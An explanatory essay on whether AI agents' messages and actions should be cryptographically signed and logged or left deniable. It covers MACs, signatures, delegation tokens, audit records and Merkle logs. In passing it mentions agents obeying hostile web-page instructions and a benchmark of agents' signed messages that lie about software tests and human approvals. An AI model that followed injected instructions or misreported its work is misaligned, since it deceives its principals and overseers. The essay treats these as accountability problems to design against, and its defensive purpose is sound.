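# Should AI agents' messages and actions be cryptographically attributable or deniable?

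## What a signature proves and what a deniable message leaves unproved

AI agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that send messages and take actions for someone with little step-by-step supervision. They write to people, companies and other agents, and some can book, buy and delete things. Cryptography offers two broad ways for a recipient to check where an agent's message came from. The sender can attach a digital signature, which gives the recipient evidence that anyone else can check later, or use a secret key shared only with the recipient, which gives the recipient the same assurance but nothing that would persuade an outsider. People who design agent systems have to choose between the two, sometimes message by message, and their choice affects who can later be held accountable for what an agent wrote or did, and by whom.

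### Ana's agent and the clinics

Ana wants a medical treatment and would rather her employer didn't know. Her agent asks three clinics about prices and waiting times, negotiates with one clinic's agent, and pays a deposit to reserve a date. Ana is her agent's principal, the party it acts for, and the clinic is the other agent's principal. The company that runs Ana's agent is the provider. The clinics' booking systems and the payment service are relying services, which receive requests from agents and must accept or refuse them.

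The enquiries and the bargaining are messages, and nothing changes if the clinic ignores them. The deposit is an action, since money leaves Ana's account. A message from Ana's agent accepting a price of 2,000 euros is harder to classify, because it may bind Ana as firmly as a payment would. *Repudiation* (Hardman, 2019), a design note for digital-identity software, gives a loan as the standard case, in which the lender has to be able to prove to third parties that the borrower, and only the borrower, took on the debt. Most conversation isn't binding in this way, and Hardman thinks it shouldn't be.

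### One message, authenticated twice

Suppose the clinic receives this message, m: "Ana offers 2,000 euros for the treatment, with a deposit of 200 euros this week." If m is unprotected, anyone who knows the clinic's address could have sent it.

In the shared-key method, Ana's agent and the clinic first agree on a secret key k. They can do this over an open network with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which each side sends the other a public value and combines the value it receives with a secret number of its own. Both arrive at the same key, which an eavesdropper who saw both public values cannot feasibly compute. The agent then uses a message authentication code (MAC), a function that turns a key and a message into a short string that nobody without the key can predict. It calculates a tag, t = MAC(k, m), and sends it with the message m. The clinic also calculates MAC(k, m) and compares the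 result with t. If they match, a holder of k produced the tag and nobody has altered the message since. Only Ana's agent and the clinic hold k, and the clinic knows that it did not write the offer, so the offer came from Ana's agent.

The clinic can't use the tag to prove the offer to Ana's employer, even if it hands over m, t and k. The employer can confirm that the tag fits, but the clinic could have calculated the tag itself, or invented an offer of 3,000 euros and calculated a tag for that. *Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP* (Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer, 2004) recommended MACs for private conversation for this reason. Even the clinic can't always be sure who sent a message. According to *JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones et al., 2015), an internet standard for protecting structured data, a MAC identifies the sender only if no more than two parties know the key and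 the recipient knows that it did not create the message. If the clinic copies k to a contractor's scheduling system, a matching tag might come from the contractor.

In the signature method, Ana's agent has a private key sk, which it keeps secret, and a public key pk, which it can give to anyone. It calculates s = Sign(sk, m) and sends m and s to the clinic. The clinic runs Verify(pk, m, s), which succeeds only if the holder of sk signed exactly this text. This check requires no secret, so the clinic can pass m, s and pk to the employer, a court or a newspaper, and they can run it too. The clinic cannot change 2,000 to 3,000, because the old signature would fail on the new text and making a new one requires sk. Everyone who checks needs a trustworthy way to learn whose key pk is, usually a certificate, which is a signed statement from an authority that ties the key to a name.

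Agent software already makes this choice, though its designers don't always have outsiders in mind. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts a gateway between an agent and its tools, which checks which user is making a request before it allows a tool call. Every user message carries a MAC over the user's identifier, the session, a hash of the text, a single-use number and the time. The gateway stores the users' keys, so its operator can be confident about which user gave an instruction. But the operator could also use those keys to compute a MAC itself, and an outside adjudicator would have to take its word that it had not. If users signed their messages with keys that only they held, the adjudicator would not have to rely on the operator's word.

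Roe's *Cryptography and evidence* (2010), a 1997 Cambridge dissertation that the university reissued as a technical report, calls the extra power of signatures "forwardable authentication" and identifies a danger in it for each side. The sender loses control over who can be sure of what she said, and a later recipient may take a genuine message out of context. For example, if Ana's agent signs "we accept 2,000 euros" without naming the clinic, one clinic can forward the message to another, and the signature will still verify. Naming the recipient inside the signed text removes most of the danger of misreading, but the sender still can't control who can be sure of what she said.

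### Deniability as a simulation

Cryptographers define deniability by whether an accuser could have fabricated the record of a conversation. *HDKEM* (Shakib, Hafeez and Munir, 2026) states the definition with an accused party P, an accuser Q who keeps the messages of a session, and a third party, such as a judge, who examines what Q presents. A protocol is deniable if there is a procedure, called the simulator, that Q can run with only its own keys and public information, and whose output the third party cannot distinguish from the record of a real session with P. Q's record is then worthless as cryptographic evidence, even if Q never ran the simulator, because Q could have produced one just like it without P.

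"Cannot tell" also has an exact meaning. Let X be a real record, Y a simulated one, and D any feasible method of judging between them that outputs 0 or 1. Shakib and his co-authors follow earlier work in requiring that

Pr[D(X) = 0] ≤ μ · Pr[D(Y) = 0] + δ,

where μ is at least 1 and δ at least 0. The closer μ is to 1 and δ to 0, the less a judge can learn from the record.

With a shared key, the simulator takes k, which the clinic already holds, chooses a text, and calculates the tag. For a given text and key, the standard MACs yield the same tag whoever does the calculation, so μ = 1 and δ = 0, and the judge can't tell a real message from a simulated one with any amount of computing power. With an ordinary signature, no simulator can exist if the scheme is secure, because it would have to forge a signature under Ana's agent's public key without the private key. The security of the signature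 scheme therefore rules out deniability under this test.

This kind of deniability creates a risk of impersonation. To simulate messages, the clinic must hold a key that can produce acceptable-looking ones. In the shared-key design, as Shakib and colleagues point out, anyone who holds the key can therefore pass as the accused party. If the key leaks, a stranger can write to the clinic as Ana's agent.

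The test also has to cover the whole session, including the steps in which the two sides agreed on k. In many protocols, the two sides sign those steps so that each knows who it is sharing a key with. *Deniable Authentication and Key Exchange* (Di Raimondo, Gennaro and Krawczyk, 2006) proves that SIGMA, a well-known protocol of this sort, is only partially deniable. A participant may be unable to deny having been active at some point, but can deny what it said and who it said it to. That might be enough for Ana, since a signature showing that her agent was running in March reveals very little. Other protocols avoid the signature by including long-term secrets in the key calculation.

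All of this concerns only cryptographic proof. The clinic can still tell the employer what Ana's agent wrote, and the employer can still believe it. Borisov and colleagues took in-person conversation as their model. Unless someone hid a tape recorder, the only evidence left afterwards is the other person's word.

### Non-repudiation and the custody of the key

Non-repudiation is the opposite of deniability. A party should not be able to credibly deny a message or action, because a third party can check the evidence. The international standard, much of which Roe drafted while working on the dissertation, calls for "irrefutable evidence concerning the occurrence or non-occurrence of a disputed event or action". Roe takes "irrefutable" to mean that the evidence should still convince someone who has examined it closely and heard both sides. It is not a mathematical proof, since no calculation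 can establish that two people made a contract. Strictly, a signature is evidence that someone or something used the signing key. Inferring that the event that should have triggered the signature also took place is reasonable only if the system around the key works as its designers intended.

The inference depends above all on who had the key. Jones et al. say one can normally assume that a single entity holds a private key, and non-repudiation requires that assumption to be true. Non-repudiation can fail because a thief copies the key or, more awkwardly, because the owner falsely reports a theft to get out of an agreement. Good security makes real thefts rare but doesn't prevent false reports, and Roe knew of no method of revoking keys that removes every doubtful case.

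Roe considers another arrangement with a problem that also applies to AI agents. Some certification authorities, the bodies that vouch for which key belongs to whom, also generate their users' private keys. If such a key is misused, the evidence can settle a dispute between two users, but not one between a user and the authority, because the user and the authority both had the key. A provider that creates and stores the signing key for Ana's agent is in the same position as the authority. The clinic can show that an acceptance was signed with the key, but the signature alone doesn't show whether the agent signed it while running Ana's errand or an employee of the provider signed it manually.

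Software adds to the difficulty because, as *AI Identity* (2026) notes, anyone with access can copy a model, a packaged program or an access key indefinitely, and the copies are cryptographically identical. One remedy is to keep the key away from the agent's own code. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes a protocol for agents that work across organisations, in which the kernel, the trusted core of the system, holds the private key and signs on request. The paper concludes that a valid signature on a log entry shows that the named agent performed the recorded action, and that the agent's role can be denied only by claiming that someone compromised the kernel. That conclusion is too strong if it is meant to apply to Ana as well as the agent. Protecting the key stops the agent from leaking it, but Roe had already observed that a malicious program can still ask the protected part of a system to sign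 things its user never wanted signed. An agent with no malicious code can do the same if it follows a hostile instruction from a web page.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of non-repudiation. Key-holder non-repudiation shows that the holder of a private key produced a signature, and engineers can achieve it reliably. Intent non-repudiation would also show that a human understood and meant the particular effect. The paper calls this an open problem because a language model's probabilistic reasoning, which leaves no cryptographic record, lies between the task Ana approved and the command her agent issued.

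A signature also doesn't make a statement true. If the clinic's agent signs the sentence "another patient wants this date", Ana can prove who wrote it but can't tell whether the other patient exists. *PCM* (2026), a message protocol that requires agents to attach evidence to their claims, includes a benchmark of 926 signed messages from real runs. Of these, 712 contain a lie, such as a false report about a software test or a human approval. The protocol treats a claim as proven only if it is supported by records that a party other than the agent wrote. All 72 claims in the benchmark that rested on the agent's own report were therefore classed as unproven, regardless of their signatures.

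For actions, non-repudiation has to cover more than a single message. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) extends the idea from experiments to agents. The first step is to decide which actions count, such as payments, messages and the launching of sub-agents. For each of these actions, the record must link the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs at the time, and the action's place in the sequence, so that nobody, including the agent and its operator, can later deny or alter any of these without a checker noticing. In Ana's case the order could matter a good deal, since her agent might have paid the deposit before or after the clinic confirmed the price.

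### Neighbouring properties

A system can have deniability, anonymity or encryption without having the other two. Discussions of agents and privacy often confuse deniability with anonymity or encryption.

| Property | What it means | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Non-repudiation | The sender cannot credibly deny a message or action, because a third party can check the evidence | The clinic shows a court the signed acceptance of 2,000 euros |
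| Deniability | The recipient is sure who sent the message but has no cryptographic proof for anyone else | The clinic knows that Ana's agent made the offer, but the tag would not convince her employer |
| Anonymity | The recipient does not learn who the sender is | A clinic answers a question about waiting times without learning that Ana is asking |
| Confidentiality | Only the intended recipient can read the message | Ana's internet provider sees traffic to the clinic but not the name of the treatment |
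| Unlinkability | Nobody can recognise two messages or actions as coming from the same source | Two clinics compare their enquiries and cannot tell that one agent wrote both |

A signed message can still be anonymous. Ana's agent can generate a fresh pair of keys and sign its first enquiry with them without attaching a name. Anyone can then check that the holder of that key wrote the enquiry, but the signature doesn't reveal who the holder is. If the clinic quotes a special price, the agent can claim it a week later by signing again with the same key, though the clinic can then link both messages to the same source. With the MAC offer, by contrast, the clinic knows whose agent it is dealing with but cannot prove it to anyone else.

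Some tools, such as ring signatures, can provide either anonymity or deniability. A ring signature shows that the holder of one of the public keys on a list signed a message, without showing which one. If the list contains a thousand patients' keys, the clinic learns only that one of those patients is asking, so the patient stays anonymous. If it contains only the keys of Ana's agent and the clinic, the clinic knows that Ana's agent signed because the clinic didn't, but an outsider can't tell which of them did. This makes the message deniable, and Shakib and colleagues build their protocol on such two-member lists.

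At least one published specification, *DIDComm Messaging v2.x Editor’s Draft* from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body, lets the sender choose among these properties for each message. It opens with a scene similar to Ana's, in which Alice's and Bob's software agents negotiate a sale. By default, an agent encrypts a message so that only the recipient can verify who sent it. The agent can instead encrypt the message without identifying the sender, or sign it so that the recipient can prove its origin to others. It can also sign a message and then encrypt it, which hides the signature from eavesdroppers but not from the recipient. Signatures are meant for cases where third parties will need proof or the sender doesn't know in advance who will read the message. The specification warns that an unnecessary signature can weaken security because the sender gives up the ability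 to speak off the record.

### From evidence to off-the-record talk

That default would have surprised the designers of the first secure email systems. *Securing Email* (Clark, van Oorschot et al., 2018) recounts that Privacy Enhanced Mail, which dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s, had non-repudiation with proof of origin among its primary goals. The signature was meant to make an email as good as a signed paper document for proving who sent it.

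Roe's dissertation argues that every security service is also a threat from some other participant's point of view, so if some people have a legitimate use for undeniable records, others will have a legitimate use for a service that avoids creating them. Roe called this service "plausible deniability", a name suggested by the security engineer Russ Housley. In one of the dissertation's examples, employers may press job applicants to obtain and hand over their own medical records. If only authorised people can verify a copy, an applicant can hand over a false one, and the employer gains less by applying pressure. The dissertation also describes a Diffie–Hellman-type key exchange that leaves neither side with evidence that it took place, because either could have simulated it alone. Roe doubted that anyone would openly ask for such a service, since admitting to using it could amount to admitting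 the lie.

Seven years later, Borisov and colleagues openly sought deniability in their off-the-record messaging protocol. They treated it as the normal condition of private conversation, without suggesting that the speakers had anything to lie about. The key exchange in the messaging application Signal is also deniable. Over the same years, cryptographers made the theory more rigorous. The 2006 paper on SIGMA extended Dwork, Naor and Sahai's definition of deniability from single messages to key exchange.

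Roe also notes that the two services can be mixed, so that some parties keep evidence of an event while others do not, or the evidence persuades only some people. Mixed cases are the likely ones for agents, so a choice between "attributable" and "deniable" is too coarse. We have to specify which party a message or action should be attributable to (the holder of a key, the provider that runs the agent, or Ana), who should be able to verify that (the clinic alone, a court, or anybody with a copy), and for how long, because evidence can weaken over time. Roe considers publishing private keys once they expire. Anyone could then forge the old signatures, so they would prove nothing unless a notary had registered them in time. The answers can also differ from one step of an errand to the next. Ana has good reason to want her three enquiries to be worthless as proof to her employer by tomorrow,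 and to want her deposit to be provable to a court for as long as the clinic might dispute it.

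## The case for signing and logging what agents do

Suppose a clinic's booking system accepts ten reservations from an agent it has never dealt with, and nobody turns up. The clinic can show that one key signed all ten requests, but it has nobody to bill. People who want agents to sign and log their actions start from losses like this. They think a harmed party needs to be able to trace an action to the agent that took it, and the agent to a person or organisation that a court can order to pay.

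The path is harder to find for agents than for ordinary software. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: agents act partly on their own, they are cheap to create, and they work across organisations. Matt Caulfield, who runs identity products at the network company Cisco, compares agents with employees, whom employers interview and check before hiring. "We hire people over weeks or months. We hire agents in minutes," he says in *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), a VentureBeat article sponsored by Cisco.

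### The argument from legal remedy

He et al. make the most explicit argument that attribution is indispensable. They help build and run China's national identity system for agents, so they have a stake in the answer. Their argument covers only agent actions with legal consequences, such as fraud, negligent harm and breach of contract. They consider observation, reputation and prevention as ways to hold agents accountable, and conclude that none gives a harmed party a legal remedy without attribution.

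Observation means that operators or the public can watch what agents do. Ordinary activity often reveals who is responsible. A card payment leads to a cardholder, and He and colleagues concede that an agent which books one household's appointments reveals its principal through what it does, whatever the identity system hides. Watching an anonymous actor can still leave no one to sue, as with the clinic's ten empty appointments. But observation would probably be enough to find Ana, and it fails mainly against people who take care to hide their identity, such as competent fraudsters.

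Reputation means that an agent has a lasting public identity and a track record, which others consult before dealing with it. A bad record helps other clinics avoid the agent, but on its own it doesn't compensate the clinic that lost fees. But a marketplace could require every agent to post a bond and use it to compensate clinics for missed appointments, without telling them who was behind the agent. The classification omits bonds, escrowed deposits and insurance, which leaves a gap in an argument by elimination. With a bond, someone still has to estimate the likely loss in advance and judge the claims, and no affordable bond would cover the leak of a thousand patients' records.

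A stronger argument for attribution is that no preventive system catches everything. Permission checks and sandboxes, which confine a program to a restricted environment, block many harmful actions before they happen, and attribution is for the harms they miss. But if an agent causes damage without using a signed channel, the victim has to fall back on conventional evidence, as He and colleagues acknowledge. How much a society should spend on prevention and on attribution depends on how many harms prevention misses and how large they are.

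That leaves attribution, which He and colleagues define as a "reliable, due-process-gated path" from an agent's action to a definite legal principal. The path must work when someone lawfully invokes it, stay closed otherwise, and lead to a specific person or organisation rather than a probable match. They classify attribution as sufficient for a legal remedy, which is too strong. The path may end at a straw principal, someone who was paid or coerced to lend their identity, and He and colleagues accept that such a person is definite without being responsible. A victim also has to prove the loss, find a court with jurisdiction, and sue a defendant who can pay. Attribution isn't always necessary either. If the clinic gives away Ana's date, she can claim against the clinic, whose address she knows, or ask her bank to reverse the payment, and she may never need to know which software made the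 mistake.

The argument succeeds when a stranger's agent causes a serious loss, no bond covers the damage and no known business stands in between. The victim then needs a name, and watching, rating or restricting agents won't reliably provide one. This supports signing Ana's deposit and her acceptance of the price, but gives no reason to sign her three enquiries. He et al. allow for this with what they call the accountability surface, the set of actions that leave a record tied to an agent's identity. A designer can require no such records, or one per session, call or message. More frequent records make more actions traceable, but they also let a service link more of the same agent's activity over time.

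Their definition requires two links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to the principal. A signature on the ten reservations shows which agent made them, but not who its principal is. A register of who owns which agent can identify the principal, but is of little use if nobody can tell which agent made the reservations.

### Giving the agent a key and a limited authority

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes mechanisms that could provide both links. Mirja Kühlewind works at the telecoms company Ericsson, and Henk Birkholz works at Fraunhofer SIT, a German security research institute. They wrote the document as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The architecture mostly combines existing standards. It is meant to let an auditor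 establish afterwards what happened, and it doesn't cover stopping an agent while it acts. The auditor doesn't have to trust the agent being audited.

Ana's agent first needs its own key. Many agents currently use an API key or a bearer token, a string of characters that a service accepts from anyone who presents it. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warn in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, that such strings don't prove identity and are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. In the IETF draft, the agent generates a key pair and keeps the private half. An authority in the organisation that runs the agent issues a short-lived credential that ties the agent's identifier to its public key. The agent shows with each request that it holds the private key, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it.

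The agent then needs a statement of what Ana has allowed it to do. The draft relies on OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. A user approves a request, and an authorisation server issues an access token, which the app presents in place of the user's password. For the deposit, the token might name Ana as the person who gave permission, her agent as the party using it, and the clinic's payment service as the only place that should accept it. It would allow the agent to pay up to 200 euros and would expire after an hour.

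If the agent hands the payment to a sub-agent, it can exchange its token for a narrower one. The new token names the sub-agent as the current actor and the agent as the previous one, so the payment service can trace the delegation chain back to Ana. Kühlewind and Birkholz keep this chain inside the signed token as cryptographic evidence, and add a plain list of the same names that systems can copy into logs and message headers to make related records easier to find. They leave the exact format of both, and a method for reconciling them, to later specifications.

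Limits on authority are harder to verify than names. Each step in a chain should only narrow what the next party may do. But according to *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an individual contributor's draft that the IETF has not endorsed, often only the issuing party's policy enforces this rule, and an outsider can't confirm from the token alone that it was followed. The clinic usually has no prior agreement with the company that issued the token. It may be able to see that Ana's agent authorised a sub-agent, but may have to trust the company's server that the sub-agent's 200-euro limit came from Ana.

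### Four records and a business-class ticket

Keys and tokens establish who may act, but the parties to a dispute about what happened also need records. Kühlewind and Birkholz want each party to record its own part. In their example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user wants a refund but can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake. Their draft proposes four types of record.

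| Record type | What it captures | In the flight case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, and conversations between agents | The user's request for a cheap flight, and what each agent then asked the next one for |
| Action | An operation, at the point where it took effect | The airline's system issues the ticket |
| Delegation | Who passed which authority to whom, and with what limits | The user's agent authorises the agency's agent to book |
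| Authorization transition | A change in permissions, such as a grant, an approval, a revocation or an expiry | The user approves a higher fare, if that happened |

Every record carries the same trace identifier and a pointer to the event that led to it, so an auditor can follow the request from one organisation to the next and look for the point where it changed. If the user's agent asked the agency for business class, that agent is probably at fault. If it asked for the cheapest fare but the airline received a request for business class, the agency's agent is probably at fault. If the airline received a request for an economy ticket and issued a different one, the user should complain to the airline. The airline's record is useful because a service has to log the request as it arrived, without relying on the agent's report.

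Finding where the wording changed doesn't settle who has to pay. "Cheap" is vague, and the business-class seat may have been the cheapest one left that day. The agency could also refuse to keep records. Kühlewind and Birkholz say their architecture doesn't solve the problem of a hostile service that won't record what happened, or of collusion among operators in every role. Even without the agency's records, a signed request on one side of the agency and a different one on the other can still narrow down where the change occurred.

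The draft's sample records contain, probably by accident, two discrepancies of the kind an auditor would look for. An assistant called agent-42 adds an event to a user's calendar at 10:00, but the user's approval of write access to the calendar is recorded at 10:02. At 10:01, agent-42 gives a sub-agent permission to send email, although no sample shows that agent-42 had that permission itself. The samples only illustrate the format and may come from different parts of an imagined run, but in a real audit either discrepancy would be a reason to ask questions.

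Ordinary logs rarely support this kind of check. As Kühlewind and Birkholz point out, a payment system's log may contain only "payment executed", with nothing to connect the payment to a request or an approval. They also want the record store to be separate from the agent. An agent's own log can help its developers find faults, but an outsider has little reason to accept it as evidence. Alternatively, each agent can run its own store and send copies of its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. This is simpler to set up but requires more trust in both operators.

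### Evidence about the machine and the time

A signature on a record doesn't show whether the program that wrote the record was the one the provider claims to run. Remote attestation addresses this. A protected part of the computer's hardware computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A verifier compares the hash with those of approved software and issues a signed statement, which the record can include or point to. The draft also allows weaker forms, down to an agent's own signed assertion, and treats missing hardware evidence as something an auditor may want to know.

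If Ana's provider used attestation, the clinic could learn that a particular version of the agent was running, with logging switched on, when it accepted 2,000 euros. The clinic would not learn why the language model accepted, and the same approved program can bargain well in one negotiation and badly in another.

A transparency log deals with later tampering. The auditing service sends the log a signed record, or only a hash of one, and the log adds the entry to an append-only list and returns a signed receipt. Anyone with the record and the receipt can show that the record existed, with exactly that content, when the log accepted it. Kühlewind and Birkholz want consequential records to go to the log before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as the network allows. The timing matters because a log can also preserve a false entry. If the provider has a day to edit the record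 before registering it, the receipt protects the edited version.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Append-only logs rely on hash functions. A hash function H turns any text into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that produce the same string. Take a log of Ana's errand with four entries:

- e₁: the agent asks for a price
- e₂: the clinic quotes 2,000 euros
- e₃: the agent accepts
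- e₄: the agent pays 200 euros

In a hash chain, each new hash covers the latest entry and the previous hash. Starting from a fixed value h₀, and writing ‖ for joining two strings, the log computes

h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂), h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃), h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ e₄).

If someone changes the quote in e₂ to 2,500 euros, h₂, h₃ and h₄ all change. Anyone who kept the original h₄ will notice, but at least one copy has to be outside the operator's control. Otherwise the operator can edit e₂, recalculate h₂, h₃ and h₄, and present a log that is consistent with itself. An outsider who holds only h₄ can tell that something changed, but needs trustworthy copies of the earlier hashes to find out where.

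Checking an entry in a chain requires the entry itself, the hash before it and every later entry. To confirm that the acceptance e₃ belongs to the log with final hash h₄, a checker needs h₂, e₃ and e₄. In a log of a million entries, confirming an early one could mean processing nearly all the others.

A Merkle tree reduces the work by hashing in pairs. The log first hashes each entry, giving a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃) and d = H(e₄). It then computes p = H(a ‖ b) and q = H(c ‖ d), and finally the root, r = H(p ‖ q). To prove that e₃ is in the log, the operator supplies d and p. The checker computes c from e₃, combines it with d to get q, combines p with q, and compares the result with r. Two extra hashes are enough for four entries, and about twenty are enough for a million. (Real logs treat entries and intermediate hashes slightly differently, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.)

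The tree also lets a checker confirm that the log has only grown. A checker who wrote down the root p after two entries can later ask for q and confirm that H(p ‖ q) equals the new root r. If the operator had altered e₁ or e₂, this check would fail. A dishonest operator might instead keep two versions of the log and show one root to Ana and another to the clinic. Ana and the clinic can catch this only by comparing roots. Where someone might compromise a single log, Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore recommend registering records with several logs and checking that the logs agree.

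### A definition of agent non-repudiation

Neither structure can reveal an action that nobody logged. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* addresses this gap by formally defining its requirements for agent records. Let D be the rule that selects which actions must be recorded. A system provides agent non-repudiation with respect to D if, for every action xₖ an agent takes with D(xₖ) = 1, the record L contains an entry eₖ that binds together the agent's identity αₖ, the observed inputs and outputs (ιₖ, ωₖ), and the position of xₖ in the session. If anyone, including the agent's operator, later denies or alters any of these, a verifier V must reject the record and locate the altered entry.

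The guarantee about inputs and outputs covers what the system recorded at the time. An auditor can't verify it by rerunning the agent, because language models on ordinary hardware don't reproduce their outputs exactly.

The paper also requires the log to be complete, meaning that an action D selects must be unable to take effect until the system has committed its entry. Telling the agent to keep a log isn't enough, since a bug or a dishonest operator could skip the entry. The paper's software, K-Veritas, places a recording hook at the point where an agent calls a tool. An independent service signs an opening entry that fixes D, the hook adds each selected action to a hash chain before the action proceeds, and the service signs a closing seal. The service sees only hashes. When several agents work together, each with its own sub-agents, every entry names the agent that acted and the top-level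 agent it belongs to, so an operator can't later shift the blame to another sub-agent without the verifier noticing.

Some identity systems can't make that last distinction. In the Chinese design, according to He and colleagues, sub-agents can share their parent's key, so a signature identifies the group but not the member that acted. That may be enough for a claim against Ana, who is responsible for all of them, but her provider wouldn't know which component to repair.

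How hard is it to defeat such a record? For experiments, the conference paper gives a bound. Let R be the record of what the observing software witnessed, and let R\* be a record that an attacker presents with a signature σ\*. Then

Pr[Verify(R\*, σ\*) = 1 and R\* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash,

where ε_sig is the probability of forging a signature and ε_hash that of finding two inputs with the same hash. Both are practically zero, so an attacker who wants a false record to pass has to break the cryptography. But the bound applies only to attackers within the paper's threat model, and that model has important exclusions. A compromised operating system can feed false information to the observing software, as can malicious firmware, the low-level code that controls the hardware. Anyone who steals the service's signing key can produce valid records of anything.

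These exclusions matter more for agents than for experiments because the operator usually controls the machine, and the definition lists the operator among the parties that must not be able to alter the record. Once the independent service has signed the seal, Ana's provider can't change the entries without detection, but it could already have arranged for the software to observe something false. The paper's proposed remedy is hardware-backed attestation, which K-Veritas does not yet include.

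The definition also leaves D open, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about D. A system could provide full agent non-repudiation with a rule that selects only payments, which would protect the clinic against a denied deposit and leave Ana's enquiries out of the record. It could also do so with a rule that selects every message, which would create a permanent, provable record of her search for treatment.

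### Who supports it, and how far it has got

Companies that sell identity software are the most enthusiastic supporters of signing and logging. According to He and colleagues, leading vendors treat "no anonymous agents" as a baseline requirement and tie every agent to a verified person or organisation. A VentureBeat article sponsored by Cisco calls for credentials tied to hardware, authorisation of individual actions and a continuous record of what every agent did. IBM's product page *Agentic AI Identity Management* has the heading "No attribution, no accountability". Their complaint is reasonable, because when an agent acts through a user's account, investigators can't tell the agent's actions from the user's. But these companies would profit from the remedy, and their case concerns agents inside a business, where the employer can already look up who runs each agent.

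Researchers had proposed similar ideas earlier. Alan Chan and co-authors proposed identifiers for AI systems in 2024 and later a broader infrastructure for agents, with attribution as one of its functions. He and colleagues cite Chan's work for the idea of continuous observation and for its careful account of how identification can reduce privacy. In 2025, Tobin South and co-authors proposed authenticated delegation, which would extend OAuth with credentials made for agents, so that a service can check who authorised an agent and for what. The IETF draft's chain of tokens takes much the same approach.

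US officials support the aim but have not settled on a system. In February 2026 the standards agency NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asking how organisations might identify agents and what information an agent's identity should include. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo and Fisher, 2026), an August post that drew on them. The post recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them, and warns that shared passwords and reflexive approvals undermine non-repudiation. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), followed in October. Also in August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for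 Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that the intelligence official Doug Cossa had called for digital identities for agents. Cossa said that the government did not yet have a unified system across its agencies.

The standards agency's project would not yet help the clinic with the ten empty appointments. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the project is not meant to identify external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might. Every patient's agent is external to the clinic. The August post says consumer uses are harder because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it from a human. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on ways to bind an agent's credentials to its user, but NIST says that work is in its early phases.

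The IETF has moved slowly too. In May 2026 Kühlewind, Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft requested a session on auditing agents at an IETF meeting, aiming to form a working group. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), the request, proposed a new data model for records and otherwise relied on adapting existing standards. The IETF declined it on 6 July, and the request's public history gives no reason. The session still took place at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and set aside time for three use cases, an overview that included privacy, and half an hour of open discussion on the scope and charter of a possible group. Such a session can gauge support but can't create a working group, which requires a charter approved by the IETF's steering group. The architecture remains an individual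 draft with no formal standing.

Heather Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, came away from the November meeting with the more basic question of why we want to identify agents at all, and what identifying them means for the people they act for (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*).

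## The case for letting agents speak without leaving proof

Flanagan's question is easy to answer for Ana's deposit, because a bank or a court may have to check who paid whom, but it is harder to say who would need to check that her agent asked about waiting times. Supporters of deniable messages start from that difference.

Most of the reasoning comes from cryptographers who were writing about people, and it needs extra steps before it applies to agents. The full argument runs as follows:

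1. People have always been able to talk privately without leaving proof of what they said, and they lose something valuable if they can't.
2. A recipient can be sure who sent a message without being able to prove it to anyone else.
3. Proof that outlasts its purpose mainly helps people who want to harm the sender.
4. Someone who speaks through an agent should keep the protection they would have had in person.
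5. Agents' messages reveal more about people than the searches and phone calls they replace.

Agents should therefore keep ordinary messages deniable and sign only what a third party must be able to check. The first three steps of this argument come from the cryptographers, and the last two extend their reasoning to agents.

### Private talk, in person and through an agent

Cryptographers often compare private talk to a walk in the woods. Leiken and Park (2025) explain in *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court* that the credibility of a walker's account of the conversation depends on how trustworthy the walker seems. Electronic messages leave long-lived records by default, often with companies that took no part in the conversation. End-to-end encryption keeps those companies from reading the messages, but it isn't meant to stop the recipient from proving what the sender wrote.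 Leiken and Park also cite research showing that people speak less freely when they know someone can monitor them.

The argument covers customers like Ana as well as friends and family. Borisov and colleagues wrote that off-the-record conversations are common and useful in business too. If Ana phoned the clinic to ask about prices, the clinic would normally have no proof of what she said. It would be odd for her to lose that protection because software asked the question for her.

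The comparison with a phone call is selective, though, because clinics also receive enquiries by email and file them. Borisov and his co-authors accepted that people expect less privacy from email because recipients commonly keep it, but thought that someone who writes a personal email rarely intends to let the recipient prove its contents to others. A recipient can still keep a copy of a message authenticated with a MAC, but can't use the MAC to prove to others who sent it. Kodathala's gateway, for example, relies on MACs but also records every decision in a hash-chained audit log. Ana can reasonably object if using an agent instead of calling the clinic herself creates proof that didn't exist before, but she has a weaker claim that the clinic should keep no record of her at all.

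### How off-the-record messaging works

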